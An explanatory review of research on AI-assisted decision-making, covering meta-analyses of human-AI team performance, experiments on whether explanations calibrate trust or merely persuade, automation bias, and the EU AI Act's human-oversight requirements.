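# Why people and AI can decide worse together than apart: causes, predictions and experiments

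## The setting: a person decides, an AI advises

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system gives advice on a case and a person makes the decision. Radiologists work this way with software that marks suspicious areas on a scan, and loan officers with software that estimates the risk of default. The arrangement is appealing because people and machines make different mistakes, so each might catch the other's. In experiments, it has mostly not worked as well as hoped. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments with generative AI and found that people with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone.

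Two research fields try to explain why people and AI can decide worse together than apart. Human-computer interaction (HCI) studies how people use computer systems, and explainable AI develops methods for showing why a model gave a particular answer.

In most of the experiments, a person sees a case on a screen, such as a hotel review that may be genuine or fake. The AI recommends an answer, sometimes with a confidence level ("fake, 80%") or an explanation, and then the person decides. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found this order in more than 95% of the systems they examined. Some researchers ask participants to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation and then let them revise, which shows directly whether the advice changed their minds. Others show the advice together with the case, as many products do, and use a separate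 group without AI to estimate what people would have answered by themselves.

### One hundred hotel reviews

An invented example makes the basic terms concrete. A moderator at a travel site judges 100 hotel reviews, each either genuine or fake. Alone, the moderator gets 70 right. The AI alone gets 85 right. Their answers overlap like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator's first answer right | 62 | 8 |
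| Moderator's first answer wrong | 23 | 7 |

With only two possible answers, the moderator and the AI disagree on the 31 reviews where just one of them is right. The AI is right on 23 of these and the moderator on 8. If the moderator never changes an answer that the AI shares, the AI's advice can change the final answer only on those 31 reviews.

The moderator switches to the AI's answer in 20 of these cases, and the AI is right in 15 of them. In the other 11, the moderator keeps their own answer, which is right in 3 and wrong in 8. The final score is 62 + 15 + 3 = 80.

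The moderator scores 80 with the AI and 70 alone. This improvement over the person alone is called augmentation. Synergy, which many papers call "complementary performance", requires the two together to do better than either alone. The example doesn't show synergy, because the AI alone scores 85. The moderator's gain from using the AI equals the good switches minus the bad ones, 15 − 5 = 10. The pair's score minus the AI's equals the good refusals minus the bad ones, 3 − 8 = −5. A person working with a stronger AI can therefore produce synergy only by overruling it correctly more often than incorrectly.

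Reliance is how often a person takes the AI's answer when it differs from their own, here 20 times in 31, or 65%. The 5 bad switches are overreliance, because the moderator followed the AI when their own answer was right. The 8 bad refusals are underreliance. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. A moderator who always did this would score 93.

This moderator follows the AI almost as often when it is wrong (5 of 8 cases, or 63%) as when it is right (15 of 23, or 65%), which the overall rate of reliance hides. Choosing at random when to follow the AI, at the same overall rate, would have worked about as well. Trusting the AI more would raise the score towards 85 and trusting it less would lower it towards 70, but the moderator could get past 85 only by telling good advice from bad.

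Real experiments have produced both this pattern and its opposite. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study that kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy (73%) the same across several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which is synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves, but the study did not test this.

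Whether the lack of synergy matters depends on the alternatives. Where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, augmentation may be the fair standard. But if an organisation could let the AI decide alone, a team that scores 80 makes five fewer correct decisions in every hundred than the AI would.

Automation bias means giving up a correct judgment, or failing to look for evidence, because of a machine's advice. Researchers can measure overreliance from people's answers alone, but to identify automation bias they also need to know how people reached those answers. A moderator who weighs the evidence carefully and still follows bad advice has overrelied on it without necessarily showing automation bias. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. If an AI gives 50 answers with 80% confidence and 40 are correct, it is well calibrated at that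 level. The same test applies to people's confidence in their own answers.

### Four ways to explain one answer

In an invented example, an AI reads the review "Absolutely perfect stay in Chicago! My husband and I loved everything, and the rooftop pool made our anniversary." and answers "fake". An explanation is any information shown with that answer about why the AI gave it. Designers can choose from several forms of explanation.

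Highlighting marks the parts of the input that weighed most in the answer, here perhaps "absolutely perfect" and "loved everything". On a medical image, a coloured overlay does the same. Feature weights assign numbers to properties of the case, such as +0.4 for superlatives, +0.3 for no description of the room and −0.1 for mention of a specific facility. Positive numbers push the answer towards "fake". An explanation by similar examples shows earlier reviews that the model rates as close to this one, with their known labels, and the moderator makes the comparison. Written reasons explain the answer in prose, for instance that the praise is general and describes nothing that only a guest would have seen. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, write such reasons easily and fluently, but the reasons may not match the computation that led to the answer.

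All four can leave the moderator unsure whether the review is fake. Suppose the AI instead points out that the hotel has no rooftop pool. The moderator can look that up in a minute, and if it is true, it is strong evidence that the review is fake, however the model reached its verdict. Verifiability is how far an explanation lets a person check that the answer is correct, rather than see how the model reached it.

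Whether an explanation helps seems to depend on more than its form. Samu, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate or Tool?*, reviewed 24 recent studies and concluded that the fit between explanation, task and the AI's correctness mattered more than how rich the explanation was. In one of the studies, overlays on medical images improved precision without adding to workload. In another, conversational explanations increased both users' trust and their overreliance on the AI.

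### From autopilots to explainable AI

This research takes its vocabulary from studies of automation in cockpits and control rooms. In 1997 the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and the engineer Victor Riley reviewed how people work with automation and distinguished several problems that arise. They define misuse as relying on automation too much, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse is automating a function without regard for the effect on the people who remain, and it is committed by designers and managers.

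They attributed much disuse to false alarms, and the false alarms to a failure to consider how rare the dangerous condition is. In a made-up example, a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and a detector catches every fault but also goes off on 1% of healthy flights. Crews would hear about ten false alarms for each true one. The crews would then understandably get into the habit of ignoring the detector, and so could miss a real fault.

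Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, argued that trust makes people rely on a system they cannot fully understand. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help achieve one's goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour that may or may not follow. Too much trust leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a malfunctioning navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers.

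Lee and See wanted trust to match capability. They call this match calibration, which is slightly different from calibration between confidence and accuracy. They also wanted trust to have resolution, meaning that it rises and falls as capability does. The moderator in the invented example has roughly sensible trust on average, since the AI is right in 74% of their disagreements and the moderator follows it in 65%, but that trust lacks resolution.

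Lee and See's first piece of advice to designers was "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust." They recommended showing operators a system's past performance and its intermediate results in a form they could understand. They expected that appropriate trust could produce synergy, with the person and system together performing better than either alone. But they also reported that pilots became more inclined to follow a system's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures.

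Later models learned their own rules from data, often in a form that no user could read. This made the advice to show the process harder to follow but also more attractive. Explainable AI offered a substitute, which was to show people the grounds for each answer. The idea was that they would notice bad grounds and discount the answer. If the highlighted word in the hotel review had been "Chicago", the moderator would have had good reason to suspect that the model was relying on something irrelevant.

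### Six predictions

That hope is one of several predictions about what happens when an AI advises and a person decides. The predictions differ in what they claim and in whether researchers made them before or after the relevant experiments. The experiments could have contradicted a prediction made beforehand, but one based on their results was certain to fit them and can be supported only by later tests.

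| Prediction | What should happen if it holds | Made in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations calibrate trust (the hopeful view) | People follow right advice more and wrong advice less | Yes |
| Explanations persuade whether or not the advice is right | People follow right and wrong advice more | Mostly drawn from results |
| People check only when checking is cheap | Explanations cut overreliance only if they make errors easier to spot | Drawn from early results, then tested in new experiments |
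| People need to know where the AI errs | Overreliance falls once people learn which cases the AI gets wrong | Yes |
| People cling to a first answer | People who have already made up their minds reject good advice | Mostly drawn from results, with older roots in psychology |
| Skill fades with disuse | People used to an AI do worse when it is gone | Yes |

The first two predictions in the table can be hard to tell apart from the team's score alone. If the hopeful view is right, a moderator who gets an explanation with every answer might follow the AI in 19 of the 23 cases where it is right and in only 2 of the 8 where it is wrong. The team would then score 62 + 19 + 6 = 87, which is higher than the AI's own score. If explanations merely persuade, the moderator might follow the AI in 19 of the 23 cases and 7 of the 8, and the team would score 62 + 19 + 1 = 82, still an improvement on 80.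 A study that reported only the team's accuracy would count the explanation as a success in both scenarios, although in the second the moderator has become worse at resisting bad advice. Researchers therefore have to look separately at the cases where the AI is wrong.

Several of the other predictions have precedents in research on automation. Lee and See noted that operators may leave a system switched off when the effort of engaging it outweighs the benefit, and the idea about easy checking applies the same reasoning to the effort of verifying an answer. They also cited evidence that people will use even faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand, and that pilots divided their attention better between raw data and a prediction display once they knew the display was only partly reliable. This is decent support for the fourth prediction, but a known, steady fault is much easier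 to work around than the scattered errors of a model trained on data, and Samu and colleagues report that many users struggle to understand where an AI goes wrong.

According to the same review, confident users tend to cling to their first answer and reject correct advice, while unsure users tend to accept incorrect advice. In the run-up to the EU's AI Act, the European Parliament warned that people who defer to AI miss chances to improve their own skills.

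### What the law assumes

When this arrangement fails, it can harm people who never chose to use AI. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, blames automation bias for harms ranging from false legal accusations to death.

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, makes the person a safeguard. Its Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI used in education and criminal proceedings. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the companies that develop these systems, called providers, must enable overseers to understand a system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly with the tools available, and override the output or stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the law calls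 automation bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names and, to their knowledge, the first cognitive bias mentioned in any EU law. They doubt that the duty should fall on the provider, because the bias arises in the organisation that uses the system, and motivation and organisational conditions contribute to it along with design. The duty is also hard to enforce. To prove that an overseer deferred wrongly, someone must know what the right decision would have been, and often nobody does. Researchers who tested nurses with an AI warning tool argue more broadly, in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), that Article 14 calls for oversight without examining how the advice changes the overseer's own thinking.

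The article depends on the more optimistic predictions in the table. Tools for interpreting output help oversight if explanations calibrate trust, and knowing an AI's limitations helps if people can use that knowledge to doubt the AI in the right cases. The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias depends on the further assumption that people who know about the bias can correct for it.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review, but an amending regulation postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

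## What 106 pooled experiments found

Most experiments on AI advice use one task and one AI system, so a single result may reflect a quirk of the set-up. A meta-analysis pools many results to estimate an average effect and look for what makes it larger or smaller. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. A co-author told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to be "quite a bit better".

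The 106 experiments came from a search of three research databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To qualify, a paper had to report how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together, with enough detail to calculate an effect size. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. Many of the experiments tested several interfaces or measured several outcomes, so the 106 experiments yielded 370 effect sizes.

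The experiments reported their results in different units, such as percentage correct, minutes or quality ratings. Vaccaro and colleagues converted them all to Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If hotel-review moderators average 70 points alone and 76 with an AI, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, the difference is 0.6 standard deviations. Small samples tend to exaggerate such differences, so Hedges' *g* includes a slight correction. With 25 people in each group, it reduces 0.60 to 0.59. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

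### Between the person and the AI

The table gives the main results from Vaccaro and colleagues. Positive numbers favour the team. From the fourth row down, every row measures synergy.

| Comparison | Effect sizes | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team against the better of the two (synergy) | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Team against the person alone (augmentation) | 370 | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
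| Team against the AI alone | 370 | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| Explanation shown | 142 | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.06 |
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.01 |
| AI's confidence shown | 101 | −0.12 | −0.31 to 0.07 |
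| Confidence not shown | 269 | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 |

The average team can beat people alone, have a small and uncertain lead over the AI alone, and still show no synergy, because synergy means beating whichever of the two is better at each task. In an invented example, the person scores 60 and the AI 80 on one task, the person scores 80 and the AI 60 on another, and the team scores 75 on both. The team's average of 75 beats the average of 70 that the person and the AI each get, but on each task the team is 5 points behind the better of the two. An organisation that knew which was better at each task would do better using that one alone.

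In decision tasks, people choose between options or give a number, while in creation tasks they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two was statistically significant, although the gain for creation tasks alone was not. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks divide more naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts, whereas in most decision tasks the person and the AI each make the whole decision and the person then chooses between their answers.

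The advantage of creation tasks may also be partly due to the poor quality of AI-generated content at the time. In these tasks, the team beat the AI alone by 1.07 and the person alone by only 0.52, which suggests that the AI was usually weaker than the person. In general, synergy was more common when the AI was weaker.

Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance. In one, physical therapists corrected the features that an AI used to assess a patient, and the AI then made the assessment. Together they were 93% accurate, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted, and the results were slightly worse than summaries people wrote from scratch. Three experiments are too few to settle whether dividing the work helps.

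### Hotel reviews and birds

The largest difference in the table is between tasks where the person did better alone than the AI and tasks where the AI did better. Vaccaro and colleagues tentatively attribute this to stronger performers knowing better when to trust themselves. Their example is the two tasks described earlier. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI on hotel reviews, and 81% alone and 90% with the AI on birds.

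The original experiment gives this explanation less support than the four numbers suggest. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) recruited 225 people for *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person judged 30 cases in one of three tasks: hotel reviews, birds or satellite images. A third worked alone, a third saw the AI's answers, and a third saw both the answers and warnings about the kinds of cases where the AI did badly.

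The AI was a mock-up whose errors the researchers had planned. It got 19 of 20 ordinary cases right, but only 2 of 5 in one difficult group and 1 of 5 in another, for a total of 22 of 30, or 73%. The researchers told participants it was 90% accurate.

The 69% and 90% figures appear to come from the people who saw the warnings. Only that group did significantly better overall than people working alone. The confidence intervals for their gains centre on 14 points for reviews and 8 for birds, which roughly match the differences in the example. Showing people only the AI's answers did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any of the three tasks.

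The second difficult group of birds consisted of two similar woodpeckers. People who saw the AI's answers without warnings did worse on them than people working alone. They came from a population that was better at the task than the AI and could tell these birds apart, but they still accepted its wrong answers. Being better than the AI was not enough for them to know when to trust themselves. With the warnings, people did no worse than those working alone.

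The results for satellite images fit the explanation better. People were about 90% accurate alone, and Cabrera and colleagues report that participants noticed and corrected the AI's errors without any warning. But their overall score did not rise significantly, because the AI was much weaker than they were and could add little.

On hotel reviews, the warnings should have made synergy easy. There are only two possible answers, so anyone told that the AI is right 20% of the time on a certain kind of review can reverse its recommendation and be right 80% of the time. Following the AI on ordinary reviews and reversing it in both difficult groups would have scored 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 out of 30, or 87%. People did not do this, and the warnings made no significant difference on the reviews that carried them. Cabrera and colleagues think participants were unsure whether to override the AI even when they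 knew it was probably wrong. Much of the warnings' benefit came from the ordinary cases, where people followed the AI more.

This partly supports the prediction that people need to know where the AI makes mistakes. That knowledge helped with woodpeckers, where people could find the right answer once they had reason to look, but not with reviews, where they couldn't find it even then.

The overall split could also arise if people judged advice equally well in both kinds of task. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 30 two-option cases, and the person follows the AI in 50% of the cases where it is right and 20% of those where it is wrong.

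| | Person stronger | AI stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which the AI is right | 10 | 20 |
| Good switches | 5 | 10 |
| Bad switches | 4 | 2 |
| Team's score minus the person's | +1 | +8 |
| Team's score minus the AI's | +11 | −2 |

The example shows synergy on the left but not on the right, although the person tells good advice from bad equally well in both. The person favours their own answers, which suits the task where those answers are usually better. The example also reproduces the pooled result that the AI's help raised people's scores more when the AI was the stronger of the two (0.74 against 0.40).

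The pooled scores aren't enough to choose between these accounts, because they don't include how often people followed right and wrong advice in each experiment. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) provides related evidence on metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well someone's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Gains from teamwork on image-labelling data rose from 2.1% to 5.8% as the person and the AI differed more in this ability. Confidence therefore seems to matter, but this doesn't establish that people who are better at a task also have more informative confidence.

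### Explanations without a chance to learn

Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to scores. If explanations calibrated people's trust, scores should have risen, so this result is evidence against that view. Explanations may still have led people to accept more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong, with the gains and losses cancelling out. Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that researchers might pay less attention to explanations and confidence displays, and more to the type of task and how people and AI divide the work.

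Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think the experiments gave explanations little chance to work. For *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, they went back to the same 74 papers and recorded whether participants had opportunities to learn. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases. Only 10 papers had any conditions with outcome feedback, which means telling people the right answer, usually after each case.

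Outcome feedback may help a moderator notice that the AI is usually wrong when it highlights exclamation marks, and start to discount the AI's answers in those cases. Without feedback, the moderator may see a hundred highlighted phrases and never find out which ones point to fake reviews. Berger and colleagues therefore expected explanations to help mainly when people also got feedback, and they estimated synergy separately for each combination of explanations and feedback. The brackets give 95% credible intervals, ranges that contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right.

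| | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Conditions with explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

The clearest finding is a loss when people got explanations but no feedback. The gain when they got both is less certain because its interval includes zero. Berger and colleagues estimated the difference between these two conditions at 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. They found no sign that feedback mattered when people got no explanations.

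These results are correlational because none of the experiments randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Researchers who provided feedback may also have chosen different tasks, more predictable AI errors or more motivated participants, and any of these could explain the higher scores. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each characteristic that Vaccaro and colleagues had studied, one at a time, and the results pointed in the same direction each time.

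The small number of studies limits that check. The estimate for explanations with feedback uses 24 effect sizes, but Berger and colleagues list only four papers that tested that combination. If those four happened to use favourable tasks, no statistical adjustment could reliably separate the effect of the tasks from the effect of the feedback.

Three datasets that recorded answers case by case provide somewhat better evidence. Their participants learned over time to follow a better-performing AI when informative signals were available, but not otherwise. Most studies report only an average over all cases, which mixes early answers with answers given after learning, so the benefit of feedback could be larger than the pooled estimates. An experiment that randomly varied both explanations and feedback would answer the question directly.

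Berger and colleagues also cite the criticism that participants in many experiments have no way to work out the right answer. If so, poor scores are weak evidence of how well people could use AI under better conditions. But some real jobs resemble those experiments. A moderator rarely learns for certain whether a review was fake, and a loan officer never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

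### What the average leaves out

Vaccaro and colleagues report a heterogeneity of 97.7%, which means that almost all the variation between the synergy results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. The estimated standard deviation of the true effects is about 1.1, nearly five times the average loss. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, 44% of the effect sizes favoured the team. The average of −0.23 is therefore a poor forecast for any particular AI system, and the factors in the table explain only part of the variation.

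The synergy estimate is also probably a little too low, because it compares the team with the better of two imperfectly measured scores. If a person and an AI are equally good, their measured scores differ only by chance, and using the higher one sets the standard too high on average. The expected error is about 0.11 standard deviations if both scores are averages over 25 independent participants, and about 0.06 with 100. It is smaller if the AI's score is fixed, and it nearly disappears when one of the two is clearly better.

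Short tests make the problem worse. Some experiments used as few as 15 images. On a random set of that size, the measured accuracy of an AI that is right 73% of the time would typically be off by about 11 percentage points. The meta-analysis does not account for this noise. The bias could explain part of the overall −0.23, but it is unlikely to explain most of the −0.54 in tasks where the AI was better, because many of the gaps between people and the AI in those tasks must have been too wide for the AI's lead to be down to luck.

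Publication bias may have inflated the 0.64 estimate for augmentation. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people working alone, as one would expect if small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern for synergy.

The choice of tasks matters too. All 370 effect sizes come from laboratory or online settings, and researchers tend to pick tasks that AI can already do well. A referee raised this about an earlier version of the paper, according to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, and added that organisations often keep people involved to catch rare, serious errors. Such errors barely affect an average score, so a doctor who makes an AI slightly less accurate overall could still be worth having if they prevent a few disasters. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the point in the published paper and recommend measures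 that weight errors by severity. However, the experiments do not show that people catch the rare errors, and the woodpecker result gives reason to doubt that they do so reliably.

### Newer AI systems

The 2024 meta-analysis mostly covers systems that came before today's language models. Its synergy estimate rose from −0.56 for papers from 2020 to −0.47 for 2021, 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for the first half of 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, notes that there was no overall loss or gain in 2022 and 2023.

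Generative AI has not produced synergy on average so far. In *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier work, Vaccaro and colleagues put augmentation at 0.53 and synergy at −0.35 (confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight unusual experiments changes the synergy estimate to −0.20. Better models do not automatically produce synergy, because they also raise the score that the team has to beat.

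The synergy figure comes from 54 experiments, because most of the 451 in the dataset did not test the AI alone. Synergy was higher where people and AI divided the work. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, unlike in the 2024 analysis. However, the new analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons, and studies with explanations may differ from the others in other ways.

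AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction for *AutoAnalysis*. The authors and an AI model from another company each checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. That model found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in its sample, but it agreed with only 83% of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading, mainly because it could not open some of the papers. The authors say larger independent checks are still needed.

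Some experiments with language models do find synergy in decisions. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order, with a conventional optimisation algorithm available in every condition. Averaged over three scenarios, people who also had a language model's advice scored 0.534, about 10% more than the 0.484 scored by the better of the person and the language model working without each other. The bias from comparing with the better of the two would, if anything, make this gain look too small.

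## Explanations raised acceptance of right and wrong advice alike

By 2021, several experiments seemed to show that explanations help people make better decisions with AI. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) re-examined these experiments in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and noticed that the AI alone would have done even better. The table gives some of the results they collected, where "team" means people who had the AI's advice and an explanation.

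| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews, first study | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Fake hotel reviews, second study | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Predicting a person's income bracket | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Fat content of meals | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| House prices (average error, lower is better) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

In the first hotel-review study, people working alone were right only slightly more than half the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. People could have gained 36 percentage points by copying the AI, so an explanation could look useful just by persuading them to follow it. There was also little room for synergy, since people with such low accuracy may have had few chances to catch the AI's errors.

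Bansal and colleagues therefore picked cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Copying the AI would then barely improve a person's score, so an explanation could raise the score only by helping people choose between the AI's answer and their own. They reasoned that explanations that did not help here would be even less likely to produce synergy where one was much more accurate than the other.

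### Beer, books and law-school questions

The experiment had 1,626 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, and others did the same with 50 book reviews. The rest answered 20 multiple-choice questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI was built on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model far weaker than current chatbots. It was right on 84% of the reviews in each set and 65% of the law questions. People working alone in pilot studies had scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the law questions.

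For each task, one group worked alone and another saw the AI's answer and confidence. The remaining groups saw both, plus one of three kinds of explanation. The first highlighted only the words that counted most towards the AI's top answer. The second explained the top two answers, so a review the AI classified as positive also had its most negative words marked in another colour. The third was adaptive, explaining one answer when the AI's confidence was high and two when it was low.

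The adaptive explanations for the reviews came in two versions. Software generated one, and for the other a human "expert", who was one of the researchers, picked the most convincing phrase on each side. No software could produce reasonable explanations for the law questions, so a researcher shortened the book's own explanation of each correct answer and wrote arguments of similar length and tone for the wrong answers, so that the case for a wrong recommendation would sound as good as the case for a right one.

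Participants found out after every answer whether they had been right. On the reviews, they earned an extra bonus if they scored above 90%, which nobody could reach by copying an AI that scored 84%.

Every group with AI advice was more accurate than either people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, while the AI scored 84%. Seeing the answer and confidence also raised people's accuracy by a relative 2.2% on books and 20.1% on law questions. None of the explanations did significantly better than showing the answer and confidence. When the top answer was explained, people scored 88% on beer reviews. Given about 100 people in each group and the spread of their scores, the explanations are unlikely to have a true benefit of more than about one percentage point on that task.

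This is a stricter test than comparing an explained answer with a bare one, because the AI's confidence already gives people a reason to doubt some of its answers. Explanations added nothing measurable even though everyone got outcome feedback, which bears on the idea that explanations need such feedback to work. However, the reviews took only about 13 minutes, which may be too short to learn much.

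### Small gains, large losses

Explanations had opposite effects depending on whether the AI was right, which the overall scores don't show. When the AI was right, people were more accurate if they saw an explanation of its top answer. When it was wrong, this type of explanation made them less accurate on beer reviews and law questions. A review has only two possible labels, so accuracy on wrong advice is the rate at which people reject it. On the law questions, people could reject the AI's answer and still choose a wrong one.

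An invented example with the same mix of cases as the beer task shows how the two effects can cancel.

| Correct final answers | AI right (42 reviews) | AI wrong (8 reviews) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Confidence and explanation | 41 | 4 | 45 |

The explanation wins one review and loses one, so the total stays at 45. But accuracy on right advice rises by only 2 percentage points, from 95% to 98% with rounding, while accuracy on wrong advice falls by 13, from 63% to 50%. In general, if the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the change in the team's score is

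*a* × (gain on right advice) − (1 − *a*) × (loss on wrong advice).

When the AI is 84% accurate, an explanation lowers people's overall accuracy only if their loss in accuracy on wrong advice is more than five times their gain on right advice. When the AI is 65% accurate, the threshold is just under twice the gain. The more accurate the AI, the more an explanation can increase people's acceptance of wrong advice without lowering their overall accuracy.

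Book reviews were an exception, as explaining the AI's top answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone got these cases right, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of the people who judged book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer and 11% for law. Their suggestion is plausible, but they made it after seeing the results, and the tasks differed in other ways.

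### Two arguments when the AI is unsure

The adaptive version grew out of a pilot study with beer reviews. In the pilot, explaining only the AI's top answer helped slightly when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. Explaining two answers reduced the harm, presumably because people who saw words supporting each answer were less likely to stop at the first convincing phrase, but it helped less when the AI was right. To combine the benefits of both, Bansal and colleagues showed the second explanation only when the AI's confidence was low, because AI errors tend to come with low confidence.

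For the reviews, they set the threshold at the AI's median confidence, about 89%, which put 25 reviews on each side. The AI was right on 24 of the reviews above the threshold, and right on 18 and wrong on 7 of those below it. The second argument therefore appeared for seven of the AI's eight errors, which is about as well as such a rule could do.

It changed behaviour in the intended direction. When the AI was unsure, people agreed with it less than those who saw only the top answer explained. On beer reviews, they also did better than that group when the AI was wrong, and when it was right they did better than the group shown two explanations. But their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who saw only the AI's confidence (*p* = 0.31 for beer, 0.28 for books and 0.87 for law). The version with experts' explanations did no better than the one with the software's.

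Below the threshold the AI was still right 72% of the time, so doubting it helped only if people could then work out the answer themselves. Above the threshold they had to find one error among 25 confident answers, and nothing on the screen showed which answer was wrong. Before the main experiment, Bansal and colleagues predicted that adaptive explanations would improve performance and that better-written ones would improve it further, but neither prediction held. They also predicted that explaining the top answer would do about as well as showing confidence. This prediction held, but they had already seen the result in the pilot.

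Average accuracy also doesn't show how much better participants could have done with the information on their screens. Other researchers have since re-analysed the data to examine this.

More participants found the AI's help useful when it came with expert adaptive explanations, even though these did not improve their scores. On beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the explanations rated the help as useful, against 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. On law questions, the figures were 63% and 45%.

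### What trust ratings miss

An earlier experiment shows that ratings can even lead to the wrong conclusion. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) examined two common shortcuts for testing explanations. One is to ask people how much they trust or like a system. The other is a proxy task, in which people predict what the AI will answer instead of making the decision themselves.

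Their participants looked at 24 photographs of meals. The question was whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI answered correctly for 75% of the meals and explained its answers either by showing four plates it rated as similar or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the other experiment, 102 people made the decision themselves, 65 of them with explanations.

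| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Deciding: trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Deciding: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's answers trusted it more when it showed similar plates, and 62% preferred that version. People who made decisions trusted the ingredient lists more, and 63% preferred them, but they caught the AI's errors much more often with the similar plates. In one case the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet-potato fries with barbecue sauce, and its four "similar" plates made the mistake visible.

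Because the AI was usually right, the 15-point difference on wrong advice hardly affected overall accuracy, which works out at 74% with similar plates and 73% with ingredient lists. A researcher who measured only trust, preference, overall accuracy or correct predictions in the proxy task would have missed that people caught more of the AI's errors with similar plates.

Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from effort. The proxy task forces people to study the explanation, while someone making a decision can skip it and accept the AI's answer. A third study hinted at this, though it had only 11 people, who talked through their decisions aloud. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task, perhaps because talking made them think harder about the explanations. The researchers also repeated the two main experiments and got the same main results.

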